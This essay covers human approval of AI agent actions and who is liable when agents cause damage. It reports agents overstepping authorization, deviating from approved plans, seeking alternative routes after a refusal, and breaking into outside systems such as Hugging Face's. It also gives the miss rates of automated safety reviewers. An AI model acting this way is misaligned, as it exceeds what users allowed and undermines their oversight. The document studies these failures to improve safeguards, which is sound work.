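Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve almost all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

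*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever is in the script, which the request doesn't show.

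Treating past approvals as a sign of what users want is also risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that learned to stop asking about anything its user usually approves could therefore be relying on approvals the user gave because they were tired or rushed.

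### How many dangerous actions do people catch?

The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with an agent in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

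Fatigue can explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why testers missed five out of six dangerous commands when they had seen few requests. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or didn't care much about a project that wasn't theirs. People might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so we can't tell how well they distinguished safe commands from dangerous ones.

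Anthropic ran the study in support of "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. The second model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People caught 6 that the model had missed, so adding human review would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, so an independent group should repeat the comparison, but moderate flaws in the study would not reverse a gap this large.

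The automated reviewer did worse in another of Anthropic's tests, letting through 17% of 52 real cases in which the company's agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of those changes. Automated review therefore has the same weakness as the agent, because both rely on a model to work out from ordinary language what someone permitted. Anthropic says automated review is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

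People can also check an agent's work carefully and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. Telling users to pay more attention won't help much if they don't know what to look for.

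A clearer request might help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared showing reviewers a log of the agent's actions with showing them a screen that restated what the user had asked for and showed what the proposed action would lead to. Reviewers who saw the screen approved fewer unsafe actions, understood more and decided faster. The sample was small, though, and the difference in approvals could be due to chance.

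Even a good approval screen has to appear before the agent makes the important change. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a person has no meaningful control if they arrive after that change or get the wrong evidence. They also need some basis for judgment besides the agent's own account. A refusal also has to stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternative paths after a refusal, so a person who blocks one command may soon see another that does the same thing.

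### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose a programmer's agent sends her 200 approval requests a day, and two of them are dangerous. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take her 100 minutes. If she approves everything without reading, she makes the right decision 198 times out of 200, her agent works faster, and on most days nothing seems to go wrong. It could take her months to learn that this was a mistake.

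A 97% approval rate also doesn't prove that people are careless. With these numbers, a perfect reviewer would refuse two requests and approve 99%. Someone who refused six requests at random would approve 97%, but would have only a 3% chance of refusing any particular dangerous request. We can't use approval rates to tell good reviewers from bad ones without knowing which requests they refused.

Over 20 working days, the programmer gets 4,000 requests, of which 40 are dangerous. With the catch rates from Anthropic's study, the results would be roughly as follows:

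| Reviewer | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A person early in a session (17%) | 7 | 33 |
| A person on average (13.6%) | 5 | 35 |
| A person after 50 or more requests (5%) | 2 | 38 |
| The automated reviewer (89%) | 36 | 4 |

If she handles each day's requests in one session, three-quarters of them come after the fiftieth, so the third row probably describes her best. The automated reviewer does much better, but four dangerous actions a month is still too many if one of them can delete a company's customer records. The agent shouldn't have permission to take an action like that.

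The share of dangerous requests is invented, and it matters a great deal. If there were only one dangerous request a year, the programmer would almost certainly miss it, but she might reasonably decide that the small chance of catching it didn't justify spending 100 minutes a day.

### Approving a plan in advance

One way to reduce the number of requests is to have the user approve a plan before the agent starts. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy for consent fatigue. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar practice among some programmers, who draft plans with their agents before work begins.

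People do seem to look at plans more critically than at individual requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of the requests. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but a programmer who rejects a plan because it solves the problem badly has at least read it.

For the inbox from the first section, the agent could propose to move 212 newsletters from nine named senders to the trash, send nothing, and delete nothing permanently. The user approves this once, and the harness then lets the agent move those 212 messages and blocks everything else. If the agent finds 30 more newsletters from a tenth sender, it has to ask again.

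The harness plays an essential part in this. Departures from the expected course, including from agreed plans, made up 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit. One user complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." If an approved plan exists only in the conversation, the agent can ignore or lose it as easily as any other instruction.

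A plan also has to be specific enough to rule something out. "Tidy the inbox" would permit almost anything, but few people would read a list of 60 steps carefully. For some tasks, an agent can't write a useful plan at the start. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault doesn't know which files it will need until it has found the cause. It could investigate with read-only access and then propose a plan for the repair.

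Rules that users write in advance have a similar weakness if they leave decisions for later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared user-written rules with approval of each action, and the rules blocked less overreach. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, only 26 settled a decision in advance, while the other 114 told the agent to ask. Under these rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went too far, and users had approved 133 of them.

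This result is stronger evidence against the advance rules people actually write than against deciding in advance. A firm ban on the agent's use of private data would have stopped all overreach of that kind in the experiment without blocking anything the tasks required. In other categories, some actions were necessary and others unwanted, so no single rule would have worked. The experiment may also overstate how well approving each action works, because people could tire of the requests over longer use.

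### Asking only about irreversible actions

An agent could instead act freely when the user can undo the result, and ask first when the user can't. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. It also suggests that agents prefer drafts and recycle bins, which make some irreversible actions reversible.

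This could greatly reduce the number of requests. About 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of agents' autonomy appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls in a day and asked only about the irreversible ones would ask about eight times. A user who spent a minute on each request would finish in under ten minutes.

Human approval works only if the harness sorts the actions correctly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do, and calls accurate sorting critical. Sorting can be hard. For example, whether anyone can undo `python3 setup.py` depends on what the script does, so the gate would have to read it. Some reversible changes, such as new bank details for a supplier, have irreversible effects.

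This rule would also miss some actions that users object to. More than a third of the oversteps in AuthorizationBench came from tasks in which the forbidden action, such as reacting to one's own proposed code change without permission, did no direct harm. A user who mainly wants to avoid damage may be happy to ignore these oversteps, but someone whose employer sees everything the agent does in their name may object to them.

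Plan approval is better at keeping the agent on its task, while requests about irreversible actions do more to limit the damage if it strays. The two work well together, since the user could approve a plan that the harness enforces and then separately confirm any irreversible step in it. But reducing the number of requests would not be enough to make people good reviewers. The testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many requests.

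Constant supervision avoids the problem of deciding when an agent should ask for approval, but it is tiring and can remove much of the reason for using an agent. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works a web browser, required its user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. Supervision helped, largely because people often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also noticed less of the manipulation, had more to keep track of and felt less in control.

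### Does it help when an agent asks?

In AuthorizationBench, agents decided when to ask the simulated user, and they contacted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent had asked (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75).

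This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, because some tasks may make agents both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. Consider an invented case with two kinds of task, in which asking has no effect at all:

| | Runs | Share in which the agent asks | Share that overstep, whether or not the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an obvious limit | 1,000 | 50% | 10% |
| Tasks with a limit that is easy to overlook | 1,000 | 15% | 30% |

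The agent asks in 650 runs and oversteps in 95 of them, or 14.6%. It doesn't ask in 1,350 runs and oversteps in 305 of them, or 22.6%. These figures are very close to the real ones, even though asking had no effect on overstepping. Zhang and colleagues' adjustment would not remove this gap, because it accounts for the field of work but not for differences between tasks in the same field.

Another difficulty is that the agent often asked too late. In 313 runs, it both overstepped and asked the user something, but in 214 of those it asked only after it had first overstepped, when the answer could no longer prevent the act. Moving those runs to the group that didn't ask would make asking look far more effective, but it would bias the comparison in the other direction, because an agent that oversteps with its first action never has a chance to ask beforehand.

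The size of the difference also varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort overstepped in 15.3% of the runs in which it asked and 16.8% of the rest. For Gemini at low effort, the figures were 2.6% and 21.4%, but it asked in only 77 of its 858 runs, and the tasks in those runs may have been unusual.

Even if asking helped in the test, the agent was asking an ideal simulated user, which answered at once, never got tired and had a list of actions to refuse. Real users approve a good deal of overreach when an agent asks, as the 133 approvals in the policy experiment show. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone treats the link as causal.

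### A study that would settle it

Two experiments would answer most of these questions. The first would test whether asking the user keeps agents within their limits. Researchers could give the same agents the same tasks and randomly divide the runs into three groups. In the first group, the agent can't contact the user. In the second, the harness makes it describe its next step and wait for an answer before it changes anything. In the third, it has to stop at the same point and ask something irrelevant, which would show whether any benefit comes from the answer or from the pause. About 400 independent runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 21.6% to 14.0%. Runs on the same task tend to turn out alike, so the researchers would need more than 400 per group, spread over many tasks.

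The second experiment would need real people working on their own projects for several weeks, using tasks they normally delegate rather than tasks from a list of known failures. Researchers would randomly assign each person to approve every action, approve a plan that the harness enforces, confirm only irreversible actions, or leave the decisions to an automated reviewer. With the participants' consent, they would occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous action, as Anthropic's vendor did. One imitation per person per day, for 100 people over 20 working days, would produce 2,000 decisions.

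The researchers should count how often agents overstepped, how many imitations people or the automated reviewer caught, how many safe actions they refused, how long the reviews took and how much work got done. Refusals of safe actions matter because an arrangement that caught every dangerous action by refusing half of all requests would be useless. The imitations would also have to be rare in every group. One in 200 requests is easy to miss, but if one in eight were an imitation, people would soon learn to expect them. Groups that see few requests would therefore need fewer imitations and more participants.

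## Who answers for the damage an agent does?

Neither instructions nor approval requests reliably hold agents to their limits, so some agents will do damage and somebody will have to pay for it. Who pays affects who controls agents. A company that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to restrict the agent, and people who may have to pay will want a say in what it can do. Control also affects who answers for the damage, because anyone who sets limits may later have to defend them. A website that vets agents can expect questions when it admits a bad one. If the law went easier on people who left everything to the agent, few would volunteer to control it.

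So each view about who should control an agent has implications for who should pay for the damage it does. If users insist on deciding what their agents do, they are the obvious people to hold liable, though most couldn't pay for a large loss. Operators could pay more easily, but if they were liable, they would want to refuse tasks that users think are none of an operator's business.

### A deleted photo album

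Suppose Elena asks an agent to delete her duplicate pictures from an album that she shares with her neighbour Tom on a photo website. The website's terms forbid AI agents. One company, the operator, sells the agent as an online service, and another developed the model. The website lets apps request permission for either a person's own pictures or a whole album. The operator always requests permission for the whole album, because that saves it some programming.

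The agent treats Tom's pictures of the same parties as duplicates and permanently deletes 1,800 of them. Tom has no copies, and he pays a specialist $3,000 to recover what he can.

Each party can blame another. Elena can point out that she asked the agent to delete only her own duplicates. The operator can reply that she shouldn't have sent an agent to that website, the developer can say that the operator granted too much access, and the website's owner can say that the site had banned agents altogether. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls this the "many hands problem".

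### The law of agency

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before programmers did. In the common law, the judge-made law of countries such as England and the United States, an agency relationship arises when two people agree that one of them, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under her control. The agent owes the principal duties, including loyalty and care. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that this law also protects third parties, by settling when a principal must honour a contract the agent made or pay for harm the agent caused.

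For contracts, the main question is authority. *Actual authority* is the authority the principal gave the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that *ostensible authority* is what the principal's words or conduct led an outsider to rely on. If Elena tells a shop that her assistant handles her orders, she may have to pay for an order she had privately forbidden. Ostensible authority doesn't help Tom, because he never relied on anything Elena told him.

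On harm, Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Under it, a principal is liable if the agent's wrongful act was within its actual authority, if she approved the act afterwards, or if she was negligent in choosing, training or supervising the agent. If Elena had sent a human assistant, Tom could have sued the assistant, and perhaps Elena too. Her instruction wouldn't necessarily have protected her, because a principal can be liable even when the agent departs from instructions, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025).

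Agency law fits software badly because software can't agree to serve anyone, has no money to pay damages and can't appear in court. Under the Restatement, computer programs are "at present" only "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so Elena is legally closer to someone using a power tool than to someone with an assistant. Kolt accepts this and uses agency law only to identify problems, such as an agent that has more information than its principal or too much discretion.

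Kolt (2026) points out that fines and prison don't deter AI agents, which value neither money nor freedom. Giving agents these values could backfire, because an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that cared about its freedom might resist being switched off.

Applying agency law to AI without changes could even reward carelessness. A principal's liability depends partly on how much she controls the agent, so a company could try to reduce its liability by controlling its agent less. Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. For Tom's photographs, the operator best fits both descriptions, because it chose the permission and can afford $3,000 more easily than Elena can.

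*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper that discusses Kolt's work, is more sceptical of the comparison. It warns that users will assume an AI agent owes them loyalty, even though the model's trainer, its host, the company selling the agent and the user all steer what it does. The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company that provides the service, which would have to take full responsibility for what the software does. That would give Tom one clear defendant. Kolt's test is harder to apply but fairer when the provider did nothing wrong, for instance if Elena had deliberately told the agent to delete Tom's pictures.

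Desai and Riedl (2026) are more hopeful about software. They argue that modern software engineering can address several of agency law's concerns, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. In the album example, a human assistant with access to Tom's pictures would have a duty to leave them alone, but an agent with the narrower permission couldn't have deleted them. The operator still needs a reason to choose that permission, and liability can provide one.

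Making the AI agent a legal person would not help Tom much. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an abstract by Shruti Rajagopalan on other nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols. She observes that they have always acted through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Suing an agent that had legal status but no such officeholder and no money would be useless.

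*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that much of this debate also assumes the common law. If Tom lived in France or Egypt, a court would start from different rules.

### Negligence

Tom can sue the people involved for their own carelessness without relying on agency law. In a negligence claim, he has to show that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused him a foreseeable loss.

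American courts sometimes judge precautions with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is its cost, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose the operator has 100,000 users, and each year 1 in 2,000 of them has an agent that deletes $3,000 worth of someone else's pictures. The expected loss is 50 × $3,000, or $150,000 a year. If supporting the narrower permission would cost $20,000, the operator was careless to leave it out.

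The cases against the others are weaker. Elena could have read the website's terms, but breaching them doesn't by itself show that she was careless towards Tom. The developer might be at fault if it knew, but didn't disclose, that the model often misjudged who owned what. The website could have kept deleted pictures in a recycle bin for 30 days.

The operator's best argument is that nobody could have foreseen this particular mistake. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits such unpredictable agents, because it could leave victims without compensation when an agent does something surprising. But courts can usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. After AuthorizationBench and the incidents of 2026, an operator would struggle to argue that it had no idea an agent might exceed its instructions.

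A California law, AB 316, rules out a related excuse. Since January 2026, anyone sued over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used can't argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Civil Code section 1714.46). The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, and the operator could still argue that the loss was unforeseeable or that Elena shared the blame.

### Product liability

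Product liability concerns the product itself, whereas negligence concerns how someone behaved. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A photo-sorting agent designed to have power over other people's pictures may have a design defect.

American courts have not settled whether to treat an AI service as a product. A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases concern psychological harm from ChatGPT conversations, but rulings on whether the software is a product would also matter for agents.

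An agent's freedom to plan also makes it harder to tell whose choice caused the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes between using an agent purely as a tool, planning jointly with it, and "autonomous drift". Ordinary product rules would govern the first case. For joint planning, the paper borrows the courts' test for independent contractors, which depends on who controlled the work. If Elena had reviewed and edited a list of proposed deletions, her case would be closer to joint planning, and she could bear more of the responsibility.

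The European Union's position is clearer. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, once member states have written it into national law. It explicitly includes software, however the customer receives it. A victim has to prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

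Tom's claim would fit this directive surprisingly well, because it covers the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes. He could claim against the maker of the agent, and also against the model's developer if the model itself was defective. But small changes to the facts would defeat him:

- If Tom were a wedding photographer and the pictures were his work, the directive wouldn't cover their loss.
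- If the agent had published his pictures without deleting them, he would need privacy law, since a leak doesn't destroy data.
- If the victim were a company, it couldn't claim at all, because the directive compensates only people. Hugging Face couldn't have used it.

### Contract, and how the parties divide the loss

Contracts settle much of what happens between the companies, but Tom has no contract with the operator, so its terms of service can't take away his claim. But they can determine whether Elena gets any help from the operator if he sues her. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often use their terms to limit liability and send disputes to private arbitration. If Elena pays $20 a month and the terms cap the operator's liability at a year's fees, she might owe Tom $3,000 and recover at most $240 from the operator.

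The website may also bring a claim against her for breaking its terms, as Amazon might against its customers after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. The operator and the developer will have their own contract, which may require one to cover the other's losses.

| Rule | Whom Tom would probably pursue | What he would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | Elena, or the operator if a court treats it as her agent | The deletion was within the agent's authority, or Elena chose or supervised it badly | Software can't be a legal agent, and she limited the task |
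| Negligence | The operator first | A reasonable precaution would have saved his pictures | The evidence is inside the company |
| EU product liability | The agent's maker, perhaps the model's developer | A defect destroyed his personal data | It excludes leaks and professional data |
| Contract | Possibly the website | The website broke a promise to him | Its terms probably limit what it owes |

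More than one of them may be liable. Suppose a court puts 70% of the blame on the operator, 20% on the website for having no recycle bin, and 10% on Elena. If each pays only its own share, the operator owes Tom $2,100, the website $600 and Elena $300. But if the operator has gone bankrupt, Tom gets only $900. Some places avoid this by letting a victim collect the whole sum from any one of the parties, who must then recover the others' shares from them. That protects Tom, but Elena could end up paying the full $3,000 even though she was only 10% to blame.

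US law on who is liable for the damage an agent does remains unsettled, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, and no single rule is likely to cover every agent.

### Lawsuits after the 2026 incidents

The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in came from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), rather than from Hugging Face. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system "or cause[s]" someone or something to access it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

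LASST relies on AB 316 to block the argument that the agents acted alone. That part of its case looks strong, since OpenAI developed the models and ran the tests itself, with no outside user to blame. The word "knowingly" is a bigger obstacle, because AB 316 doesn't stop OpenAI from arguing that it didn't know. LASST's answer, as Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, is that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The warnings from May to early July support that. But the court may require LASST to show that OpenAI knew the agents were entering Hugging Face's servers, not just that they had misbehaved inside the company.

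LASST wasn't hacked itself, so it also has to show that it is entitled to sue. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST claims that it spent staff time and resources on the incident, and says this is enough under California's Unfair Competition Law. It is asking for an order to stop OpenAI from letting its technology enter other people's systems without permission. Such an order might prevent another break-in, but it wouldn't compensate Hugging Face for this one.

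Hugging Face asked OpenAI directly for $100 million in computing resources as compensation, Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight. If a well-known technology company finds a lawsuit too much trouble, someone like Tom is unlikely to bring one over $3,000.

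Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI under the state's law against unfair and deceptive practices. His original complaint predates the break-in and concerns ChatGPT's effects on consumers, especially minors. It seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. After the incidents, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. The request cites the attacks on Hugging Face, Ruby Gems and an Australian government website.

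No liability ruling or settlement in these disputes appears to have become public by early December. So far, the disputes show which arguments lawyers think are worth making, but little about what a victim can expect to recover.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the operator would pay for damage its agent does to outsiders even if it had been careful. Tom would have to prove only that the agent deleted his pictures, without reconstructing a decision about permissions that a programmer made two years earlier. The operator would also have to count the harm as a cost of doing business, so it might decide that some tasks aren't worth offering, which it would have less reason to consider under a negligence rule.

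Someone other than the operator could often prevent the damage more cheaply. If the operator always pays, a website has little reason to build a recycle bin, even if it would cost almost nothing. A court could let the operator recover part of the money from the website afterwards. This would bring back some of the arguments about fault that strict liability was supposed to avoid, but Tom could collect his $3,000 before the companies had them. This arrangement seems worthwhile for harm to outsiders, but it is much less attractive for harm to users, who can choose a cheaper agent and accept more risk.

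### Compulsory insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the person who owes it can't pay. Ravi, who runs a booking agent on his own laptop, might owe forty restaurants more than he has. For the same reason, most countries require drivers to insure against harming others. An insurer could also refuse to cover an agent that has an unlimited payment credential, which could lead operators who never read government guidance to adopt sensible limits.

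Agents are hard to insure because many can fail at once. Car crashes mostly happen one at a time, which lets an insurer predict next year's claims from last year's. The photo operator's 50 expected claims a year come to $150,000, or $1.50 per user. If a faulty model update made 20,000 agents delete a neighbour's pictures on the same day, the claims would reach $60 million, or 400 years of premiums at that price. Insurers also have very little past data for estimating the chance of such a failure.

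A law could cap the insurance required for any one event and have a shared industry fund pay for damage above the cap. American nuclear power plants have a similar arrangement. The fund would have to charge riskier operators more, because otherwise careful companies would pay for careless ones. It makes sense to require insurance first for agents that can move large sums or run code on the open internet and, until there is better data, to exempt an agent that sorts one person's photographs.

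### A duty to notify victims

People can't protect themselves from damage they don't know about. OpenCode, whose hosted service stores users' keys to AI providers, told some users in the autumn that those keys had leaked. Some reported unauthorized charges of up to $1,700 in one night, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust. Only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder first has to know that the key has leaked.

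Many places already require companies to report leaks of personal data. A broader reporting duty would also cover cases where an agent does a lot of damage without leaking personal data, such as by deleting files or planting code.

The most awkward problem with this duty is that it could discourage companies from looking for incidents, since they can notify people only about those they have found. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old records, and a rival that never searched would have had nothing to report. A duty to notify therefore needs a duty to monitor agents and keep records, with a larger penalty for failing to look than for reporting late.

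TechRadar's complaint that the October guidance neglects victims is strongest here. The guidance is voluntary, so Tom couldn't make the operator notify him, and it gives him no right to money or to the operator's logs. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance does ask operators to share technical details of incidents with NIST and the NSA. That will help the agencies and other developers learn from an incident. A victim preparing a claim needs many of the same details but has no comparable way to get them.

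### The records a victim would need

Even under strict liability, Tom has to prove which agent deleted his pictures. To recover from Elena or reach the right company, he also has to show whose authority it was using. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that accountability depends on separating one AI's actions from another's, because otherwise a court may blame the wrong principal. Here is what he would need:

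| Question | Record that could answer it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did an agent or Elena herself delete the pictures? | A log of each deletion, with the time, the account and the app | The website |
| Which agent was it? | The agent's identifier or its own credential | The website and the operator |
| What was running? | The versions of the model and the harness | The operator |
| What did Elena allow? | Her full request and any approvals | The operator, perhaps Elena |
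| What could the agent reach? | The permission the operator requested, and when | The website and the operator |
| Did anyone else influence it? | What the agent read, including captions and messages | The operator |
| Did it pass work on? | Links to any other agents it started | The operator |
| What did Tom lose? | A list of the deleted files | The website |

Tom has none of these, and almost everyone who does is somebody he might sue. Companies also routinely delete old logs, so he would have to ask quickly. If the agent logged in with Elena's password, the website's records may show only that Elena deleted the pictures.

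The permission shows only what the agent could do, so Tom also needs Elena's original request. He would also want a record of any attempts the harness blocked. If the agent had already tried to delete other people's pictures ten times that month, the operator could hardly claim that another attempt was unexpected.

An agent's log has to record individual actions. BeyondTrust's research, cited by Lebanon24, found that coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests. That is roughly ten commands per request, so a log of the requests alone would omit nearly everything the agents did. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to examine what evidence investigators need, and participants in its workshop asked for clearer responsibilities among vendors.

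Keeping all of this also puts users' privacy at risk. To limit that risk, the operator could keep the full log under restricted access and send an outside body only its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. When Tom sues, a court could order the operator to hand over the entries about his pictures, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed the log after the operator sent it.
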